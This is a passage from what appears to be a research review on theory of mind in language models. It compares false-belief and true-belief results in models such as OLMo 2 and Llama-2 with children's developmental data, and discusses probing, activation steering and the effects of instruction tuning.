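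The vector is described as isolating a contrast between knowledge states, but it captures only a difference in wording. The two wordings differ in more than the verb, since one sentence describes a state and ends "in the", while the other describes an action and ends "from the". A vector from pairs with "thinks" and "knows" would be a cleaner test of the anti-presupposition. Holding out a scenario shows only that the effect carries over between 12 stories with the same plot.

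The experiment gives good evidence that something inside the model can push its answer towards the start location regardless of what Sean saw. A vector for his belief would have to move the answer towards whichever location he has in mind.

### Asking about the character who moved the object

Rivière and colleagues kept all 192 stories and changed only the name in the last sentence, from Sean to Anna. Anna moved the book herself and always knows where it is, so the right answer is the basket in every story, whatever Sean believes.

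When the sentence said "Anna thinks", OLMo 2 13B on average gave the box a higher probability than the basket, even though Anna had just put the book in the basket. The only other model to make this error was the tiny Pythia-14M. Compared with the implicit cue, "thinks" shifted the base-2 log-odds by 3.19 towards the box, which multiplies the ratio of the box's probability to the basket's by about nine. This fits the anti-presupposition, since nobody would normally write "Anna thinks the book is in the basket" if she had just put it there.

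A second result is harder to explain by wording. The model was more likely to predict that Anna would go to the box in stories where Sean had missed the move. Sean's ignorance raised the log-odds of that answer by 1.35, or the odds by a factor of about 2.5, although the question wasn't about him. Perhaps the model represents that somebody in the story is mistaken without firmly linking the mistake to one person. If so, part of its apparent sensitivity to Sean's belief could come from this less specific signal, even with the implicit cue.

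We can find out by comparing how much Sean's ignorance changes answers about him with how much it changes answers about Anna. A much larger effect for Sean would mean that the model had attached most of the information to the right character. This comparison would measure belief attribution better than either of the differences in the tables above, because a signal that only marks the story as being about a mistake would cancel out.

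### Children who pass false-belief tasks and fail true-belief ones

Many children also get worse at true-belief stories. Schidelko, Proft and Rakoczy (2022), in *How do children overcome their pragmatic performance problems*, describe a U-shaped curve. Children under four answer correctly. At about four, when they begin to pass false-belief tasks, they start to fail the true-belief versions, and succeed again only from around age ten.

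In *True or False*, Fabricius, Boyer and colleagues derived such a curve from the hypothesis that children reason about perceptual access before they understand belief. They tested it in three studies with 188 children. On this account, a child of four or five uses two rules. The first is that people know about a thing if they can see it and don't know about it if they can't. The second is that people who know act correctly and people who don't know act wrongly. A child can use these rules to give the right answer about Maxi without considering what he believes, as Fabricius's experiments with a third box also suggested.

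The same rules give the wrong answer in a typical true-belief story. A character watches the object being moved, leaves and comes back. She can't see the object now, so by the first rule she doesn't know where it is, and by the second she will go to the wrong place. In *Perceptual Access Reasoning (PAR) in Developing a Representational Theory of Mind*, Fabricius, Gonzales and colleagues (2021) conclude that children understand neither false nor true beliefs until middle childhood. A Monograph Matters commentary on their work (2021) argues that only this theory predicts the U-shape.

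Oktay-Gür and Rakoczy (2017), in *Children's difficulty with true belief tasks*, defend another explanation, that the question confuses children who already understand belief. The question is trivial because everyone present has seen where the object went, and people don't usually ask what someone thinks, or where she will look, unless she might be wrong. Schidelko, Huemer and colleagues (2022), in *Why Do Children Who Solve False Belief Tasks Begin to Find True*, argue that when children see no obvious way for her to be wrong, they suspect they have missed a perspective. Three-year-olds avoid this problem because they take the question literally.

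Several results support this explanation. Children had no trouble when the task had no spoken question, or when the experimenter announced "a baby question". Pesch and colleagues describe a finding that children did much better on true-belief tasks when these came before false-belief tasks than when they came after.

Schidelko and Rakoczy (2025), in *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?*, tested the two accounts against each other with 165 children aged four to seven. A cat saw a flower go into one box and later saw it move to another. In half the conditions, the cat then left and came back, nobody reminded the child what the cat had seen, and the experimenter asked where the cat would look first. According to the perceptual-access account, all these features should cause errors. Independently of these changes, half the conditions added a cow that had missed the move, and the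 experimenter asked about both animals. The cow gives the experimenter a reason to ask about the cat, because one of the animals is wrong about where the flower is.

The main analysis covered the 117 children who had passed a separate false-belief task. When the true-belief task had the features expected to cause errors and no cow, these children answered 20% of the questions correctly, well below chance. They scored above chance in the other three conditions. The most informative of these kept the same features but added the cow. Children tended to answer correctly about both animals, although neither of Fabricius's rules gives the right answer for both.

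Fabricius replied in 2026 that older children might account for this result, since four-year-olds in that condition answered only 55% of the true-belief questions correctly. Rakoczy and Schidelko answer in *More Evidence for the Standard Account of Theory of Mind Development* (2026) that he included children who had failed the false-belief task. Among those who passed, every age group scored at least 75%. They are right that this is the relevant group, but it is small. With children spread evenly over four ages and four conditions, there were only about ten of each age per condition before exclusions. They also acknowledge that their analysis of this condition was exploratory, and they allow for a compromise in which children have a concept of belief but sometimes fall back on the simpler rules.

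### Which children the models resemble

The true-belief stories about Sean should mislead a child who reasons from perceptual access. Sean watches Anna move the book, goes to the kitchen and returns to a room where he can't see it. A model using Fabricius's rules should therefore answer "box" with either cue. But with the implicit cue, OLMo 2 13B answers 90% of these stories correctly, so it doesn't seem to follow those rules. Defenders of the account could say that the word "thinks" triggers the rules, much as they say the question about where someone will look first does. The explanation would then depend on what the wording implies, as the account's opponents argue.

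The pragmatic account fits better, because it also attributes the error to a hint that someone is mistaken. But children fail when the experimenter asks where a character will *look*. That question corresponds to the implicit cue, which the 13B model handles well. The model's errors are tied to the verb, so they differ from children's errors, which come from being asked about a person's perspective at all.

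A mistaken second character also had opposite effects on the children and the model. The cow's false belief helped children answer correctly about the cat. In the test by Rivière and colleagues, Sean's false belief made the 13B model's answers about Anna worse. The comparison isn't exact, because the children answered questions about both animals and the model completed a sentence about one person. Still, the children apparently used the contrast to keep the two perspectives separate, whereas the model seems to have mixed them.

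The models also show no clear sign of the recovery that children make by about age ten. The 32B model beats the 13B model on true-belief stories with "thinks" by only eight stories out of 48. The largest models in the study by Kouwenhoven and colleagues have 70 billion parameters, and much larger ones might well recover.

One set of results suggests that the word "thinks" need not cause a model to answer wrongly. In some of the stories by Steele and colleagues, two people paint a cup different colours, and Carol sees only one of them do it. The model must then complete "Carol thinks the cup is". If Carol saw the second painter, her belief is true. Three seven-billion-parameter models did well whichever painter she saw. Carol always misses one of the painters, so a writer has a reason to say what she thinks even when she is right. However, just before the question, the text says whom she saw,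 which makes the answer easy to find. The models may also have been too small to show the strong bias, which appears in OLMo 2 only at 13 billion parameters.

A variant of the Sean story could test this in the 13B model. Anna moves the book from the box to the shelf while Sean is away, and he comes back in time to watch her move it from the shelf to the basket. He missed the first move but knows where the book is. If the model then completes "Sean thinks the book is in the" correctly, its failures on the ordinary true-belief stories come more from the oddness of "thinks" in those stories than from an inability to represent what Sean knows.

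## What instruction tuning changes

When a model answers questions about false-belief stories better after post-training, the tuning may have created a representation of the character's belief, strengthened a weak one, or taught the model to use one that hadn't affected its answers before. The early-competence view predicts that tuning mainly helps a model use what it already represents. Better answers alone can't show which change occurred, because any of the three could produce them.

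### Probe accuracy before and after tuning

Bortoletto and colleagues compared protagonist probes for base models and tuned versions of the same models. Tuning raised probe accuracy by up to 29 percentage points in Llama-2-7B and up to 26 in Pythia-6.9B, but made only a marginal difference in Llama-2-70B. Probes for the tuned 7B Llama model were more accurate than those for the 13B base model, which reached about 80%.

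The Pythia gain is probably less meaningful than the Llama one. Probes for the tuned Pythia-6.9B did about as well as those for the base Pythia-12B, which reached only about 60%. Subtracting 26 points would put the base Pythia-6.9B at about 34%, far below chance. The 26 points may therefore come from the layer with the largest gap, where overfitting had pushed the base model's probe below 50%. If so, much of the gain is only a return to chance. A score near 60% is also well short of the 75% baseline for a linear probe, which the tuned Llama-2-7B exceeds.

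The slight gain from instruction tuning in Llama-2-70B suggests that pretraining had already produced nearly everything a linear probe could find. The base model also answered the questions well, so its competence wasn't hidden before tuning.

### What a frozen probe would add

Bortoletto and colleagues trained a new probe for each model, so higher probe scores after tuning don't show that tuning strengthened an existing representation. The two probes' weights need not point in similar directions. The tuned model could carry a clearer signal along the base model's direction, or information that the base model lacked along a new one. Tuning could also have changed which tokens carry the information. The probe reads the last token, and a chat model is trained to reply when the text ends, so it may be more likely to gather information about Noor there. The base model might hold the same information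 at earlier words.

A frozen probe, trained on one model's activations and tested on the other's without retraining, could distinguish some of these possibilities. The test is reasonable for a base model and its tuned version because tuning starts from the base model's parameters, so a given direction may well keep its meaning. It wouldn't work between Llama-2 and Pythia. The table shows two possible outcomes, with invented numbers.

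| Probe trained on | Probe tested on | If tuning strengthened the old direction | If tuning produced a new direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| base | base | 65% | 65% |
| tuned | tuned | 88% | 88% |
| base | tuned | 80% | 52% |
| tuned | base | 68% | 50% |

Separately trained probes give only the first two rows, which are the same in both cases.

A base probe that scores only a little above chance has mostly fitted noise, so its failure on the tuned model would mean little. In that case, training a probe on the tuned model and testing it on the base model would be more informative. Tuning may also shift all the activations by a constant amount, which would distort a frozen probe's outputs even if the direction had survived, so researchers should first subtract each model's average activation. Comparing the two probes' weights directly would be a poor substitute for this test, because when a probe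 has many more weights than training examples, quite different directions can fit equally well, even within one model.

A frozen probe could also help show when belief representations appear. Researchers could train one on a tuned OLMo 2 model and apply it to the model's pretraining checkpoints. If it worked at late checkpoints and failed at early ones, that would show roughly when the direction appeared, although directions may drift over a long training run.

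### Tuning and the answers of Llama-2-13B

The effect of tuning on answers differs from its effect on probes. Bortoletto and colleagues tested Llama-2-13B and its chat version on three BigToM tasks:

| Task | True belief, base → chat | False belief, base → chat |
|---|---|---|
| Infer the belief from what the character saw | 52% → 84% | 44% → 56% |
| Predict her action from what she saw | 59% → 78% | 50% → 51% |
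| Infer her belief from what she did | 46% → 72% | 49% → 48% |

Instruction tuning raised true-belief accuracy by 19 to 32 points, but false-belief accuracy rose clearly on only one task. The chat model seems to have become better at following the story and choosing between two options, which is enough when the character's belief is true. Its accuracy is still near chance when the belief is false. The base model failed both kinds of task, so the chat model is more like a child who passes true-belief tasks but fails false-belief ones. This makes it a better place to look for hidden competence.

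Instruction tuning doesn't always help. On the first task, Llama-2-70B got both versions of a story right 78% of the time, compared with 56% for its chat version.

### Steering the model towards correct answers

To find out whether the models had information that their answers didn't use, Bortoletto and colleagues changed their activations. For each training story $p$ they took a positive completion $c^+$, presumably the correct answer about the character's belief, and a negative completion $c^-$. They averaged the difference between the activations over the set $D$ of stories:

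$$v_l = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{D} \left[ a_l(p, c^+) - a_l(p, c^-) \right]$$

Here $a_l$ is the activation vector at layer $l$. The correct answer is oat milk in one story and wilted flowers in another, so the details should mostly average out. They then added a multiple of $v_l$ at every token after the prompt and compared the probabilities of the two answers on test stories. The method is called contrastive activation addition. These are the results for inferring a belief from what the character saw:

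| Model | True belief | False belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 44% → 66% | 44% → 71% | 44% → 54% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 56% → 70% | 56% → 72% | 55% → 57% |
| Llama-2-13B | 52% → 85% | 44% → 88% | 35% → 66% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 84% → 97% | 56% → 94% | 47% → 91% |
| Llama-2-70B | 90% → 99% | 87% → 97% | 78% → 95% |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 69% → 92% | 75% → 97% | 56% → 89% |

Steering might itself impose the answer. A vector that pushed every answer towards the state before the event would raise false-belief accuracy even in a model with no information about Noor. The "think" vector that Kouwenhoven and colleagues added to OLMo 2 had this kind of effect.

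The last column is good evidence against this objection. The two versions of Noor's story have opposite correct answers, so steering with the same vector can't by itself produce both. The vector also doesn't contain the fact that Noor missed the swap. When Llama-2-13B-chat gets both versions right 91% of the time with steering, it must be getting that fact from the story. The model therefore had relevant information that its unsteered answers often didn't reflect.

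The last column is also safer because the separate scores may be inflated. Steered Llama-2-13B fails 15% of the true-belief versions and 12% of the false-belief versions. Even if no story had both failures, it would get both versions right in 73% of stories, but the reported figure is 66%, so the three columns can't all describe the same set of answers. Perhaps the best steering layer or strength differed between columns, and each separate score came from steering suited to one kind of story.

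The steering results still don't show that the hidden information is a representation of belief, since the vector may only make the model respond more to phrases like "does not see". The vector also improved answers to control stories in which the event changes nothing, so part of its effect may be a general improvement in choosing between options.

Bortoletto and colleagues used the same vectors on the other two BigToM tasks, with uneven results. In Llama-2-13B-chat, success on both versions rose from 31% to 87% when the model had to infer a belief from an action, but only from 38% to 54% when it had to predict an action. The first task also asks what the character believes, so it resembles the one that supplied the vectors. If steering had made a belief available for general use, one would expect action prediction to improve more.

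Llama-2-7B-chat shows the risk of relying on probes, because the belief label is easy to decode from the model but neither tuning nor steering got it into the answers. Tuning raised its probe accuracy more than that of any other model for which the paper gives a figure, but its unsteered answers look as if it always chose the same option letter. Steering raised its success on both versions by only two points, to 57%, which is still about what always choosing the same letter would score.

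### Two surveys with different conclusions

Results from the Sean stories are mixed on whether instruction tuning helps. Trott and colleagues surveyed 41 models and found no reliable effect of instruction tuning on accuracy after controlling for size and training tokens. Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested 17 models, most in several versions, and found gains for both instruction-tuned and reasoning versions.

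Kouwenhoven and colleagues report their results as changes in the log odds of a correct answer, relative to base models:

| Effect | Change in log odds | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | +0.33 | 0.07 to 0.57 |
| Extra effect of instruction tuning with the implicit cue | +0.37 | 0.02 to 0.72 |
| Reasoning training | +0.74 | 0.10 to 1.39 |
| Extra effect of reasoning training with the implicit cue | −1.09 | −1.93 to −0.24 |
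| Extra effect of reasoning training in true-belief stories | −0.93 | −1.73 to −0.11 |

The paper's interpretation suggests that the main effects describe false-belief stories with "thinks". If so, the extra effects have to be added to them to get the effects for other stories. On this reading, instruction tuning doubles the odds of a correct answer in implicit false-belief stories. Reasoning training doubles the odds when the sentence contains "thinks" but lowers them by about 30% when it doesn't, so reasoning versions would depend more on the word than base models do.

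The surveys may disagree partly because Trott and colleagues gave each model a single accuracy score over all 192 passages. Implicit false-belief stories make up a quarter of these, so a 20-point gain on them would raise the overall score by only five points, and a loss on true-belief stories could cancel it. The tuned models in their survey averaged 59.4% and all 41 models averaged 56.4%, so the base models must have averaged about 53%. Some of that six-point gap reflects the choice of models, since the weak Pythia family appears only in base versions.

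The gains from instruction tuning are also less certain than the intervals suggest. The regression by Kouwenhoven and colleagues accounts for differences between model families but not for similarities between variants of the same story. That probably makes the intervals too narrow, and two of them only just exclude zero. It seems likely that instruction tuning helps a little in implicit false-belief stories and has no dependable effect on the test as a whole.

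Another possible explanation is that sentence completion is an unfair test of models that have learned to answer questions. Trott and colleagues checked this by giving 21 tuned models the stories in each model's own chat format, followed by a question such as where David thinks the wine is. Average accuracy rose only from 59.4% to 62%, and the best models didn't improve. If sentence completion had greatly understated the models' competence, the chat formats should have raised accuracy more.

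### Supervised and preference tuning in OLMo 2

OLMo 2 is useful here because its developers released the model after each post-training stage. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation somewhat improved the smaller models' scores on false-belief stories. The 32B model gained least, which isn't surprising, since its scores were already high.

Post-training mostly made little difference on true-belief stories, but the 32B model became much worse, and so did the 1B model with the implicit cue. Before tuning, the 1B model mostly named the real location, whatever Sean had seen. Tuning may simply have weakened that preference, which would raise false-belief scores and lower true-belief scores without any new sensitivity to belief. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that the 32B model may be following the typical plot of a false-belief test too closely.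 It may also have shifted towards the start location, since its false-belief scores had little room to rise.

Rivière and colleagues report that the 13B model improved markedly after instruction tuning on implicit false-belief stories, where it had been only slightly above chance at the end of pretraining. Its true-belief scores changed little, so the difference between the two conditions must have grown. This is better evidence of increased belief sensitivity than a rise in false-belief accuracy alone. But the model's accuracy with "thinks" hardly changed in either condition, so tuning did not remove the errors associated with that word.

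The improvement could come from strengthening the 13B base model's existing sensitivity to what Sean had seen. It could also come from new examples, since the post-training data may include other stories about mistaken characters. The data are public, so researchers could remove such stories, repeat the supervised stage and see whether the gain remains. If it does, the early-competence view would have much better support.

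### The cooperative-pressure hypothesis

*Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2023) compared four base models and seven instruction-tuned models with 37 children aged seven to eight and 36 aged nine to ten. The tests covered false beliefs, beliefs about beliefs, non-literal remarks such as white lies and sarcasm, and long chains such as "Helen thought Sam did not believe that she knew". Averaged over all the tests, no base model reached the children's level, but several of the larger tuned models did.

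Van Duijn and colleagues proposed that instruction tuning resembles the social pressure on humans to cooperate. Children grow up among people who reward them for cooperating in conversation and may exclude them if they don't. Cooperating requires them to take the other person's perspective into account. Tuning similarly rewards replies that suit the user, so it might make a model better at coordinating with someone else's perspective, which would help it on theory-of-mind tests.

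The evidence for this was indirect because the base models were mostly different models from the tuned ones, and smaller or older than the best of them. The tests also differed, since base models had to complete sentences while tuned models answered questions. The researchers made some allowances, such as giving base models the correct answer before asking them to explain it, but they suspected that prompt length was still a problem. On the simplest false-belief test, most base models scored above the children, who averaged only 0.45 out of 1, probably because they had to type and justify their answers.

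Van Duijn and colleagues also mention a less ambitious explanation, that models acquire most of their abilities in pretraining and tuning teaches them to apply their knowledge appropriately. This is close to the early-competence view. The two explanations could be tested by comparing tuning on helpful conversations with tuning on an equal amount of text in the same question-and-answer format but with no user to please, such as quizzes about where things are. The conversations should improve belief reasoning more if cooperation is what matters, but the quizzes might do nearly as well if tuning only helps models apply what they know.

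Three years later Kouwenhoven and colleagues, including two of the original researchers, used the Sean stories to test the hypothesis and called the result nuanced. Tuned models did better overall, but the gains depended on the cue and on whether the character was right. A general improvement in perspective-taking should help whether or not Sean has seen the move. The benefits in OLMo 2 also began with supervised fine-tuning, which doesn't reward the model's own replies. One could keep the hypothesis by counting the example replies as a cooperative influence, but it would then be hard to distinguish from learning by exposure to a particular kind of text.

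### Reinforcement learning on theory-of-mind questions

General instruction tuning might contain too little practice with beliefs. In *Can Small LLMs Learn a Robust Theory of Mind via RLVR?*, Sarangi and Salam (2026) trained small models directly on theory-of-mind questions, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. According to *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025), which seems to be an earlier version of the study, similar training had improved mathematical and logical reasoning in ways that carried over to new problems. The study tested whether the same would happen with theory of mind.

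Sarangi and Salam trained models on various combinations of three sets of theory-of-mind questions, HiToM, ExploreToM and FANToM, and tested them on others, including OpenToM. The models improved on the kinds of question they were trained on, but the improvement mostly didn't carry over to tests with different characteristics. Scores on a new test sometimes rose, but at unpredictable points in training and without a matching rise on other new tests. Sarangi and Salam conclude that the models had probably overfitted to the training questions.

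This result is the clearest evidence of new learning in the work on post-training, but the learning seems to have been narrow. That narrowness counts against the idea that small models have a general understanding of belief that a little practice can bring out, because practice on one set should then have helped with the rest. It also conflicts with what theory-theory would predict if the training had taught a new concept of belief. The result best fits the cue-based version of the language view. It may not apply to larger models, which have more for such training to build on.

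Large reasoning models seem to do better, since de Haan and colleagues found that they cope more consistently with altered stories and prompts. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that reasoning training did harm, but they used a different measure, the probability of the next word immediately after the story, which gave the models no chance to write anything out first. Their reasoning models also came from only two families, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3. Reasoning training may improve the answer a model reaches after working through the story while making its immediate answer less reliable. Testing the same OLMo 3 model on the Sean stories both ways would show whether this is right.

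### Hidden competence or new learning

The steering experiment with Llama-2-13B-chat is the best evidence for hidden competence. Steering also improved its base model, from 35% to 66% on both versions, which suggests that some of the information was there before tuning. But without steering, the base model answered poorly even when the character's belief was true, so part of the gain may have come from a better ability to answer two-option questions. The chat model provides clearer evidence because it could already answer the true-belief questions.

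Results from Llama-2-70B suggest that tuning can also hide competence. The chat model answered fewer stories correctly than the base model, yet probes worked slightly better on it, and steering raised its rate of answering both versions of a story correctly from 56% to 89%. The information apparently survived tuning, but the model became worse at using it. None of the developmental theories predicts this, although a supporter of early competence could say that the chat format created a new task demand.

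The gain in probe accuracy in Llama-2-7B is harder to classify. Tuning made the belief label much easier to decode, either because the model learned something new or because the information moved to the token being probed. A frozen probe could test part of this, and probes at earlier tokens of the base model could test the rest by checking whether the information was already there. In OLMo 2 13B, tuning seems more clearly to have strengthened an existing sensitivity, because the base model's answers already depended on what Sean had seen.
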